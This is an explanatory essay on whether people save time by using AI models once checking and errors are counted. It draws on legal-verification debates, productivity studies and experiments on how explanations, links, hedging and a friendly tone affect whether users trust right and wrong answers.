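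The signal misses wrong answers that have a high probability. Asaria and colleagues report such answers on 36 percent of all questions, apparently with a looser threshold for declining than in the results above. Current frontier models have far more knowledge than these small ones, so the figures don't apply to them. Chat apps also don't normally display word probabilities, and a model's statement that it is confident is a different signal, which users may interpret in their own way.

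A user can at least see when an assistant declines to answer. On SimpleQA, OpenAI compared gpt-5-thinking-mini, which declined 52 percent of the questions, with the older o4-mini, which declined 1 percent:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |

The newer model gave about a third as many wrong answers and almost as many right ones. But more than half of the answers it gave were wrong, so an answer from a model that often declines is not necessarily reliable. Some models, such as Gemini 4 Carbon, have since become much better at this.

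Users can also judge an answer's reliability by how popular its subject is. In the study by Asaria and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model got 89 percent of the questions wrong in the quarter with the least popular subjects, compared with 32 percent in the best quarter. But this pattern doesn't hold for every model. *Beyond Questions* reports that between 51 and 54 percent of Llama 4 Scout's statements were correct, whether the subject was popular or obscure.

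A model can also be wrong about familiar subjects. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) describes a kind of hallucination that occurs mainly on popular subjects and involves internal activity similar to that of recalling a true fact. A model could make this kind of error by repeating an outdated tax rate that most of its training text still gives, and neither signal would warn the translator.

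## Whether users come out ahead once checking and errors are counted

The translator's gains and losses were based on invented numbers. Real users have to do the checking themselves, and some researchers doubt that much of the saving is left afterwards. Lawyers have argued about this more than most people because they answer to a court for every statement they submit.

Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that lawyers often gain very little from AI. His argument has four steps:

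1. Generative AI reproduces patterns in its training data without any built-in link to the facts, and users can't see how it arrived at an answer.
2. Lawyers have duties of honesty and must not mislead a court. They therefore have to check whatever they use, and the more it matters, the more important the check.
3. The net value of an AI tool is what it saves in time and money, minus the cost of checking its output by hand.
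4. In core legal work, accuracy matters so much that checking uses up most of the saving.

Yuvaraj's paradox is that any gain in efficiency brings a "correspondingly greater imperative to manually verify". In his view, automated checkers don't solve the problem because they may have the same flaws. In a shorter article, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), he calls the paradox a hypothesis and accepts that AI can be useful in some contexts. He cites a 2024 study in which AI tools made for law firms hallucinated between 17 and 33 percent of the time.

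LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*, a sympathetic commentary, gives the example of an AI model that does ten hours' worth of legal research and returns 25 citations. The lawyer has to confirm that each case exists and supports the point it is cited for, which could easily take eight hours, or about 19 minutes per case. At 24 minutes per case, she would save no time.

The fourth step is the weak one. High stakes explain why a lawyer can't skip a check, but they don't make the check slow. Confirming a filing deadline takes the same few minutes in a murder trial as in a parking dispute. For this reason, the translator's calculations kept the stakes separate from the time spent checking. Yuvaraj's explanation is that mistakes do more harm to clients as lawyers trust AI more, but this again concerns the stakes. His conclusion holds only if checking takes nearly as long as the work the AI replaces,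 and that has to be measured.

### Replies from practising lawyers

*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, a critique published on the Canadian legal website Slaw in November 2025, points out that Yuvaraj has no data showing that cases found by AI take longer to verify than cases found in other ways. Lawyers already check junior colleagues' memos and experts' reports. According to the critique, even a mediocre AI draft saves time because editing is faster than writing from scratch.

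The point about other ways of finding cases is strong, because a lawyer who finds 25 cases in a database should also read them before citing them. Suppose she spends four of her ten hours searching, four reading and two writing. If AI does the searching and writing and she still reads every case, she saves up to six hours. LLRX's example counts all of the reading as extra work created by using AI, but it is extra only for lawyers who used to cite cases without reading them, which Slaw's critic says many litigators do.

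A British lawyer who replied in the comments disagreed with most of this. An invented case can take longer to deal with than a real one, because it is hard to be sure a case doesn't exist. AI may also leave out an important case, and reading the cases it did cite won't reveal the omission. To find it, the lawyer would have to repeat some of the search and lose part of her six hours.

People who edit an AI's draft may also remember less of it than if they had written it themselves, a drawback that counting hours doesn't capture. In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (Kansas Press Association, 2026), Karen Feigh, who studies how people work with automated systems, mentions a meta-analysis of 86 studies which found that people remember what they produced themselves far better than what they only read. A lawyer who edited a brief instead of writing it may therefore find it harder to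 answer a judge's questions about it.

Some of the disagreement arises because the sources discuss different tasks. According to Law Journal Newsletters (2026), checking takes little effort for low-stakes tasks and a lot for core legal work. Yuvaraj mostly discusses work for the courts, and his critic complains that he gives only one paragraph to lawyers who never go to court. A firm could save time by using AI to summarise its meetings and lose time by using it for court filings, so an average of the two would be of little use.

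Slaw's critic also thinks that Yuvaraj relies on outdated studies, but *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) compared eight generations of ChatGPT and found no consistent fall in the rate of hallucinated legal citations. It also tested automated checkers on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with planted errors. The best checker scored 68.8 percent on F1, a measure that combines the share of errors a checker finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. The checkers had the most difficulty detecting misrepresentations of real cases, which are also the errors most likely to affect the outcome of a lawsuit.

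*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) argues that tools can reduce review time if they separate the easy citations from those that need a careful reading. But a lawyer who only confirms that each case exists, or who accepts the model's own explanation of why it is relevant, may miss important errors.

A lawyer could also check less if she knew where her tool goes wrong. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that Opinion 512, the American Bar Association's guidance on generative AI, permits less checking when earlier tests give a lawyer a reasonable basis for relying on the results. Most lawyers can't run such tests, so they have to check everything or take a significant risk. If a tool misquoted one case in 1,000 but misstated the court's decision in one case in 20, a lawyer who knew this could skip checking most of the quotations and concentrate on the decisions. Part of the checking burden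 that Yuvaraj describes therefore comes from not having these figures.

Even a large saving for the lawyer might not lower her client's bill. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology lists human oversight as one of three bottlenecks that could keep legal services expensive. The others are regulation and the adversarial nature of the work, since a side that can write more cheaply may write more, and the other side then has to reply.

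### Drafts that get cheaper while checks do not

Three economists have extended the argument from law to the whole economy. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe two costs that change at different speeds. The cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result falls slowly if at all, because it depends on people's time and experience, and on how long it takes to find out whether a decision was right. They call the difference between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to check the measurability gap. The two costs sort all work into four zones:

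| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

Suppose an analyst needs ten hours to write a market report and two hours to check one that someone else wrote. If an AI system cuts her drafting time to five hours, the total including the check is seven hours. If the system needs none of her time for drafting, the total is two hours. She therefore can't work more than five times as fast as before unless the check gets shorter. If her firm has 40 hours a week for checking, it can approve at most 20 reports a week, however many the system drafts.

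Catalini and colleagues predict that firms will increasingly use the other 1,980 too. They call this "privately rational" because the firm keeps the gains while other people bear part of the losses. In the same way, the client bore most of the loss from the translator's unchecked invoice. A firm that had to pay for all the damage would have no reason to release a report that costs more in damage than it earns. Catalini and colleagues therefore recommend stricter liability and public investment in ways of checking AI output.

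Catalini and colleagues also expect qualified checkers to become harder to find. People learn to judge work by doing it, and firms that automate junior jobs stop training the experts they will later need. The paper cites a study that found a 16 percent relative fall in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Senior experts are also turning their knowledge into training data for systems that may replace them.

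The prediction depends on checking continuing to take a lot of expert time, which Catalini and colleagues assume rather than measure. They name ways to make checking easier, such as tools that condense what an AI agent did into something an expert can assess quickly, and AI-based practice that trains experts faster. If a summary tool cut the analyst's check from two hours to 12 minutes, her firm could approve 200 reports a week instead of 20. Catalini and colleagues are more sceptical of having one AI system check another, because the two may share blind spots, much like websites that copied a tax rate from each other. A checker that has to compare each claim with the original document should be less prone to this problem.

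### Customer support and consulting

Neither argument shows how much users gain and lose in practice. The clearest evidence comes from studies that count finished work, because their results already include the time people spend reading, checking and rejecting what the AI suggests.

In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large business software company. The company introduced an assistant based on GPT-3, a model from 2020, to different agents at different times, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those still waiting. The assistant followed each chat and suggested replies, which the agents could use, edit or ignore. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average.

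Less skilled and less experienced agents gained the most, resolving 30 percent more problems per hour. Agents with two months' experience did as well with the assistant as agents with more than six months' experience did without it. The best agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their conversations fell a little. They still followed the suggestions increasingly over time.

When software outages made the assistant unavailable, agents who had used it were still more productive than before they got it, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely. They had apparently learned from it, and counting only the minutes saved per answer would leave out this benefit.

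Customer-service agents at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, showed a similar pattern. In a field experiment described in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), the weakest fifth of agents followed the AI's suggestions 39 percent of the time, and the strongest fifth followed them 18 percent of the time. Following them less often is sensible for strong agents if they usually have a better reply of their own.

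Results were more mixed for management consultants, whose work was more varied. In the field experiment behind the phrase "jagged technological frontier", Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group business tasks to do, some with GPT-4 and some without. They released the study as a working paper in September 2023, and it appeared in a peer-reviewed journal in March 2026, according to Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026).

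Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, such as coming up with ideas for a new shoe. Consultants who used the model completed about 12 percent more tasks, worked about 25 percent faster and produced better work than those without it. The researchers designed another task to be beyond the model's ability. Consultants had to work out which of a company's brands to invest in from a spreadsheet and interview notes, and the notes contained details that changed the answer. About 84 percent of those without AI got it right, compared with 60 to 70 percent of those who used GPT-4.

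Whether such a consultant comes out ahead depends on how often she meets a task unsuitable for AI without recognising it. Suppose AI saves her an hour on each suitable task, saves nothing on an unsuitable one, and makes her 19 percentage points more likely to get the unsuitable one wrong. If a wrong recommendation loses her 20 hours, using AI loses her an average of 3.8 hours on each unsuitable task. She breaks even when about one task in five is unsuitable. GPT-4 is long outdated, and current models could probably solve the brand problem, but other tasks are difficult for them.

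### Product research and medical questions

Consultants and support agents know their subject, but people who ask an assistant about an unfamiliar subject are closer to the translator's position. Two experiments tested such people.

In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Sofia Eleni Spatharioti and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned people to compare cars using either a search tool based on GPT-3.5 or an ordinary search engine. Those with the AI tool finished sooner, needed fewer queries and enjoyed the work more. Their decisions were about as accurate as the other group's when the tool's information was right, but when it was wrong, many relied on it anyway and did worse.

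The participants therefore saved time on every question but were less accurate on some. The experiment can't show whether this was worthwhile overall, because the researchers chose what share of the questions the tool would get wrong. A buyer would have to weigh the minutes saved against the error rate on the questions she actually asks and how bad it would be to buy the wrong car. Chatbots of that time also answered mostly from memory, whereas today's assistants can look up a car's specifications.

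The medical experiment had a more discouraging result. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked them to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a family doctor. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all models from 2024, or whatever source they would normally use at home.

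| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | less than 34.5% | less than 44.2% |

People with an AI model did no better than the control group on either measure. Much of the model's knowledge was lost in the conversation, partly because users often left out symptoms the model needed. When the model mentioned a relevant condition among others, users also didn't always recognise it as the likely one.

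A more accurate model alone would not have fixed this. The models already named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time when given the full description, so perfect medical knowledge could have added only about five percentage points. An assistant that asks about missing symptoms might have helped much more. Better models could, however, have directly improved the choice of action, which the models got wrong in 43.7 percent of cases even on their own.

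The error rate that matters to a user therefore includes errors that come from how she asks the question or understands the answer. If the translator forgets to mention that she is self-employed, the model might give her the correct rate for companies. A benchmark would count that answer as right, but her invoice would be wrong.

Such losses are common when people and AI work together. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, covered more than 100 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. People may still do better with the AI than without it. If a layperson would be right 40 percent of the time alone and a model 90 percent, a combined score of 60 percent is 30 points below the model's score but 20 points above the layperson's.

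### Time saved as users report it

Most people who use AI at work have no control group, so they go by their impressions, which can be wrong. In a trial in early 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI, and for those they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They took 19 percent longer with AI but thought afterwards that it had made them 20 percent faster.

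The economist Carl Benedikt Frey attributes most of the slowdown to time spent writing prompts, waiting, and reviewing and correcting the results (*AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, Social Europe, 2026).

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported in February 2026 that AI now seemed to save time. It estimated time savings of 18 percent for programmers who had also been in the first trial and 4 percent for new recruits, though neither result ruled out no effect. Many programmers had withheld tasks from the trial that they didn't want to do without AI, so METR thinks the real gain was probably larger. The slowdown found in the first trial is therefore out of date, but the gap between how fast the programmers felt they worked and how fast they actually worked is still a reason to be careful with surveys.

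Several software companies have published surveys in which workers estimate how much time AI saves them and how much of that time they then lose. Slashdot's *AI's Productivity Boost?* (2026) describes a survey by Foxit, a document software company, of 1,000 office workers and 400 executives in the US and UK. Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* reports others, including one by Workday, which sells personnel and finance software. For Foxit, the last column is calculated from the reported times.

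| Survey group | Time saved | Time lost again | Share of the saving lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foxit, executives | 4 h 36 min a week | 4 h 20 min on checking | 94% |
| Foxit, other office workers | 3 h 36 min a week | 3 h 50 min on checking | 106% |
| Workday, employees | 10 h | nearly 4 h on corrections and rewriting | 37% |

By these figures, the executives Foxit surveyed gain 16 minutes a week and the other workers lose 14. But a Slashdot commenter pointed out that the calculation may count checking twice, because people estimating how much time AI saves them may already have subtracted the time they spend reviewing its work. If so, the other workers gain the full 3 hours and 36 minutes. The survey therefore doesn't show whether these workers save substantial time or lose a little.

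Workday instead asked about the time people spend fixing poor output. This leaves out the time they spend reading output that turns out to be fine, which is probably one reason its figure is lower.

The accounting-software company Sage found that 48 percent of finance professionals spend at least 15 hours a week on verification, and 19 percent spend more than 30. Finance departments checked their figures long before they had AI, so these hours may well include work they would have done anyway. Accounting Today also cites a poll by the reporting-software company Insightsoftware, in which only 20 percent said that checking AI output frequently creates extra work, while 63 percent said it sometimes does.

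All four companies sell products to the kinds of offices they surveyed, and some recommend buying AI that is easier to review. The surveys are good evidence that many workers regard checking as a large part of using AI. They can't show whether those workers come out ahead, because nobody timed their work or counted the errors their checks caught.

Workers might find it hard to estimate checking time. Feigh points out that people generally know when they have finished writing something, but a person checking a text doesn't know whether it contains an error or where to look. If she finds one, she has to correct it and check again. Feigh concludes that the studies so far don't establish a universal "tax" on AI use, only that the speed of the first draft is a poor measure of productivity.

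### Where the gains survive

Users are most likely to come out ahead when they can check answers quickly. Catalini and colleagues observe that the first AI products to become popular were chatbots, image generators and tools for short pieces of code, whose output people can often judge within seconds. Finance departments seem to do the same, since Sage's respondents reported introducing AI first where they could review the results quickly. The translator can tell almost at once whether a suggested phrase sounds natural in her own language, so an assistant that offers her five phrases saves time even if three are bad. Five suggested tax rates would not save her time, because she would have to look up the correct one.

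In Sage's survey, 71 percent of respondents said they would reject an AI tool that was right 99 percent of the time if it couldn't provide readable reasoning for every decision. That can be reasonable, because a 1 percent error rate is too high for some uses if nobody can find the errors. But the reasons a tool gives may not be the ones behind its decision, so a link to the invoice or bank entry behind each figure would be more useful.

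Checking matters less when mistakes do little harm. A lawyer who uses AI to suggest questions for a first client meeting can ignore the silly ones, and nothing she has promised a court depends on the rest. Such gains are consistent with Yuvaraj's argument, which concerns work where a mistake can seriously harm the client.

Users are also more likely to come out ahead on standard questions, as they did in customer support, where many people had asked about the same problems before. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the largest gains on moderately rare problems rather than the most common ones. Agents seldom saw these problems, but the system still had enough training data on them. For the translator, the usual layout of a Canadian invoice is probably a question of this kind, since it is new to her but many people have written about it. AI is less likely to help her with an unfamiliar treaty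 rate that changed last year, because much of what people have written about it is now wrong.

Finally, an assistant can help a great deal if the user's alternative is poor. Yuvaraj compares AI with a competent lawyer doing the work by hand, which is the right comparison for a law firm, but many people never get a lawyer. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the US, found in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help or not enough with 92 percent of their serious civil legal problems. A tenant who would otherwise guess whether his landlord can evict him might be better off with a tool that is wrong a quarter of the time.

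The medical experiment gives reason not to assume this. People in its control group also had no doctor to ask, but with their usual sources they did at least as well as those who used AI. The tenant also has to know which facts about his lease to mention, and he is less able than a lawyer to notice a wrong answer. If a wrong answer persuades him to stop paying rent, he could lose a home he would have kept if he had guessed and continued to pay.

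## How users decide which answers to believe and which to check

The translator's calculations assumed that she weighs an answer's chance of being wrong against how much harm a mistake would do and how long a check would take. Few people do this with numbers, but many tell researchers they do something similar.

In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people online, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about how they use ChatGPT. Of those who used it, 38 percent said they always verify its output, 51 percent said they do so selectively and 11 percent said they never do. One respondent was more likely to check an answer if a mistake would have a large impact, if they knew too little to judge the answer themselves, or if it seemed illogical. In the earlier model, the impact of a mistake is the loss *L*, and the other two factors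 are clues to the error rate *e*. The respondent didn't mention how long the check would take or whether it would catch the error.

Another respondent trusted an answer 100 percent if a mistake would be acceptable, but only 70 to 80 percent if the answer had to be correct. These percentages make sense as a rule about when to act on an answer, but not as an estimate of how often ChatGPT is right.

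Several people relied on gut feeling and checked only the answers that struck them as strange. Ryser and colleagues recommend using intuition when no better check is feasible, though they warn that it can create unwarranted confidence. Users may notice a date in the wrong century this way, but probably not a wrong tax rate that sounds plausible.

People don't always describe their own checking accurately. Some respondents who said they always verify also admitted accepting ChatGPT's summaries uncritically. The sample may also have been unusually careful, since the researchers recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email. Ryser and colleagues cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66 percent of employees relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy.

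*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a report on a Pew Research Center survey, found that chatbot use in the US is growing even though opinions of AI tilt negative. Forty-nine percent of adults now use chatbots, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). In a separate survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that a quarter use chatbots to diagnose symptoms, and that nearly everyone who gets health information this way finds it at least somewhat helpful. But people can find an answer clear, reassuring and useful for talking to a doctor without knowing whether it is right, so their satisfaction is weak evidence of accuracy.

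### What users do

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded how people checked answers instead of relying on their descriptions of what they did. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer, and each person saw three right answers and three wrong ones. Participants could question the chatbot further, open a web search with one click or use any other source, and a browser extension logged the pages they visited.

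Most people were consistent in whether they checked the chatbot's answers on ordinary websites, as opposed to other AI tools. Across the six questions, 82 people did so every time, 63 never did, and only 54 did so for some questions but not others. Yet when asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 people described checking under certain conditions.

People were less likely to visit other websites if they trusted chatbots more, and more likely to if they thought a question was hard for the chatbot. But they visited other websites about as often when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong, which suggests that they could not sense which answers were wrong.

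The result is still compatible with what Ryser and colleagues' respondents said about stakes. All six questions carried the same small reward, so people who check only when a lot depends on the answer had no reason to check some answers more than others.

Anthropic (2026) looked for signs of checking in 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. In 12 percent of them, Claude produced an "artifact", such as a document, a program or an interactive tool. Users gave more detailed instructions in these conversations, specifying a format 14.5 percentage points more often than in the others. But they checked facts 3.7 points less often and were less likely to point out missing context or question Claude's reasoning.

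Anthropic offers several possible explanations. People may assume a polished product is finished. Factual precision may matter less in these tasks, since designing a screen layout requires less of it than analysing a law. Or users may check the work outside the conversation, by running the program or showing the draft to a colleague.

Because of the last possibility, the count is better evidence of how often people express doubts to Claude than of how often they check its answers. Anthropic also found that users who refined their requests over several messages were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning, but longer conversations give them more opportunities to do so.

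### How well users' confidence matches accuracy

Users who don't check an answer can judge it only by what it says and how it says it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can do this by showing 301 participants answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o. Each participant saw 40 questions and estimated the probability that the model had answered each one correctly. Most of the multiple-choice questions were too specialised for participants to answer unaided, and the researchers told people not to look up answers to the trivia questions.

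People who saw the models' ordinary explanations gave a right answer a higher probability of being correct than a wrong one only 59 or 60 percent of the time, slightly better than chance. The probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers were higher for the right answer 75 to 78 percent of the time. The explanations therefore conveyed very little of the models' useful information about which answers were doubtful.

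People also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions, perhaps partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-3.5 got 55 percent right and PaLM 2 got 50 percent, so anyone who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have been too confident. The same confidence might be about right for a current model. The choice of questions doesn't so easily explain why people were bad at telling right answers from wrong ones.

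Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write a long explanation, a short one, or just the answer with a phrase such as "I am sure". The median length was 64 to 115 words for the long versions, depending on the model, and 9 words for the shortest. People picked out the right answer in 54 percent of pairs with the long versions and 57 percent with the shortest, a difference that could be due to chance.

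On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers after seeing the model's. They chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time. On the questions where they overruled it, they were right 33 percent of the time and the model 39 percent, so they would have done slightly better by always accepting its answer.

### Explanations and visible reasoning

AI assistants usually explain their answers without being asked. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the effect of these explanations by giving 308 people questions with two possible answers, along with responses from a fictional assistant called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each response came with a one-paragraph explanation, three links, both or neither.

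The researchers took the questions from books of surprising facts and kept 12 that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly. This choice of questions probably explains why people accepted more wrong answers than right ones when Theta gave no explanation or links. The table's last two columns are calculated from the acceptance rates, and the last assumes that people would behave the same way with a more accurate assistant.

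| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Correct final answers if the assistant is right 50% of the time | Correct final answers if it is right 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 45% | 60% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% | 69% |
| Links | 73% | 68% | 53% | 67% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% | 52% | 71% |

Explanations made people accept more of the assistant's answers, both right and wrong. Whether this helps them overall depends on how often the assistant is right. If it is right 85 percent of the time, explanations would raise the share of correct final answers from 60 to 69 percent, because there would be many more right answers to accept than wrong ones.

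On questions the assistant gets wrong, however, an explanation makes the error harder to discover. It raised people's confidence in their final answers to these questions from 4.9 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale and reduced the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65 to 28 percent.

Many models now also display some of the reasoning that precedes an answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether this helps people who can follow the reasoning but probably couldn't solve the problem themselves. High school graduates judged answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong. Each group of 25 saw the answers alone or with one of several kinds of text, including the model's full reasoning and a separate argument that the answer was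 right.

People who saw only the answers accepted 60 percent of the right ones and 54 percent of the wrong ones. Those who also saw an argument for the answer accepted 74 percent of the right ones and 58 percent of the wrong ones, and those who saw the full reasoning accepted 75 percent and 54 percent. Palod and colleagues conclude that both kinds of text persuade people without informing them. Their figures don't support this very well, since the reasoning increased acceptance of right answers by 15 points and didn't change acceptance of wrong ones. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so any of these percentages could easily be off by ten points.

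Participants' sense that they understood the reasoning was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. When they found the reasoning helpful, they accepted 87 percent of the answers, but only 56 percent of their judgements were correct. When they didn't find it helpful, they accepted 36 percent of the answers, and 67 percent of their judgements were correct. Reasoning that seems unhelpful may therefore be a useful warning, but users can take little reassurance from finding it helpful. Participants accepted the fewest wrong answers, 47 percent, when they saw arguments both for and against.

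### Links and contradictions

In the experiment with Theta, links on their own led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. These links were real and mostly accurate, which is not true of every assistant's links. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people gave the right answer 37 percent of the time if they opened a link and 24 percent of the time if they had links but didn't open any. Some of this difference may be because careful people are more likely to open links.

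Links also raised people's confidence when the answer was wrong. Several participants told Kim and colleagues that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible. A link meant to help people check an answer can therefore make checking seem unnecessary.

Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, so the text alone was enough to show that the answer was wrong. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which means Brazil's share is just under half. People still accepted 70 percent of these answers, compared with 83 percent of wrong answers with consistent explanations. The researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so the three questions may have differed in other ways.

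None of the 12 explanations for right answers contradicted itself, so a contradiction is strong evidence of an error. Finding no contradiction is much weaker evidence that the answer is right, because nine of the 12 explanations for wrong answers were also consistent. By these figures, if the translator was 85 percent sure of an answer before looking for contradictions, finding none should make her only about 88 percent sure. Contradictions may also be rarer in ordinary use. To get matching explanations for right and wrong answers, the researchers asked ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, and a model may contradict itself more often when it defends a false answer that someone else chose.

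Asking the assistant more questions can expose a contradiction, but it can also make people more confident for no good reason. In a smaller study by the same researchers, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT, then tried again with suggested prompts, such as asking it to explain step by step or say why it might be wrong. One participant noticed that ChatGPT had given two different years for Tesla's first car, and found the right answer after three more rounds of questions. But people gave the same answer the second time in 44 of 47 cases. Across all 47 cases, their confidence rose in 19 and fell in eight.

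### Expressions of uncertainty

An assistant can also express doubt in words. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a September 2023 experiment that asked 404 people yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers that Microsoft's Copilot had produced that summer, and half of those answers were wrong. For some groups, the researchers added a phrase of doubt to a randomly chosen half of the answers.

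People agreed with 81 percent of the answers when there were no such phrases and 75 percent when some began with words like "I'm not sure, but". Impersonal versions such as "It's not clear, but" had a smaller effect, which may have been chance. The table shows how often people gave the right answer themselves:

| Group | When the assistant was right | When the assistant was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant without doubts | 89% | 33% |
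| Assistant with "I'm not sure" on half of its answers | 90% | 48% |
| No assistant | 78% | 65% |

The researchers placed the phrases at random, so "I'm not sure" was no evidence that an answer was wrong. The phrases seem to have worked partly by making people more careful in general. When a wrong answer carried no expression of doubt, people in this group still answered correctly 44 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent in the group that never saw the phrases. They also became less willing to use the system. If an assistant hedges on everything, users may learn to ignore its hedges or stop asking it questions, although the experiment was too short to show either.

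People searched much less for themselves when they had the assistant. Those without it based their answers on their own web searches about 93 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for those whose assistant expressed no doubts. This may be partly because the assistant's answers already came with links. But on questions the assistant got wrong, people who had it did much worse than people who searched for themselves.

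People respond sensibly when a model expresses more doubt about answers that are more likely to be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues estimated that matching a model's wording to its internal confidence would make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, though it did not make their final answers more accurate.

### A conversational or friendly manner

The tone of an answer can affect whether people believe it, even when its factual content stays the same. In an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, 477 people put a question to what they thought was a new AI health assistant and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that people found the information more credible when the chatbot was more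 conversational.

Some participants could press a button to check whether evidence supported the answer. Nearly half did so when pressing it was optional, and trust fell only among people who pressed a button. A small icon warning that the information might be wrong was not enough to lower trust. Every answer in the experiment was false, so the results can't show whether a conversational manner also makes people more willing to accept true answers.

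The study by Yazan and colleagues included both right and wrong answers. Some participants got a warm version of the chatbot, which began with "Amazing question!" and used emojis but gave the same facts as the neutral one. The odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot. The odds of agreeing with a right answer were also nearly twice as high, although that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Yazan and colleagues emphasise the effect on wrong answers, but the two effects are so similar that warmth probably made people more likely to agree whether the answer was right or wrong.

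Warmth had no clear effect on whether people checked or on how many questions they got right. One reason may be that each question had four options, so people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one. Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth when explaining how they decided what to trust, and four of them saw it as a reason for doubt.

### Why the cues mislead

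Length, detailed reasons, references and a confident tone are reasonable signs of competence in a person. A tax adviser who doesn't know a treaty would find it difficult to write four detailed paragraphs about it, and one who made them up would risk losing clients. A language model can easily write those paragraphs without knowing the treaty, and it has no clients to lose if they are wrong.

Suppose a human adviser is right 85 percent of the time and gives a detailed explanation with 80 percent of right answers but only 20 percent of wrong ones. Right answers are then four times as likely as wrong ones to come with an explanation, so a client who receives one can be about 96 percent sure of the answer. Now suppose a model is also right 85 percent of the time but explains 95 percent of its answers, whether they are right or wrong. Its explanations are no evidence that an answer is right, and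 the user should still be 85 percent sure. A user who trusts the model's explanations as much as the adviser's will be about 11 points too confident in nearly every answer.

Kim and colleagues think models explain their answers by default because developers train them on people's ratings, and people prefer longer, more detailed answers. If so, training makes answers look more competent without necessarily making them more accurate, and apparent competence becomes a less useful guide to choosing between sources than it once was.

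The experiments show that these cues affect belief, but most don't show why. People might accept an explained answer only because they have no other way to judge it. Liao and Sundar's experiment provides the most direct evidence that people judge chatbots partly as they would judge a person. The conversational style weakened people's usual assumption that machines lack human intuition and judgement.

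### Rejecting right answers

People can also reject right answers when these cues are missing. In the experiment with Theta, people rejected a third of the right answers that came without an explanation or links. Some said a one-sentence answer felt incomplete, and 29 said they went against Theta because it gave no sources. The translator might therefore be less likely to believe the correct rate when an assistant gives it in one line than when it comes with three paragraphs of padding.

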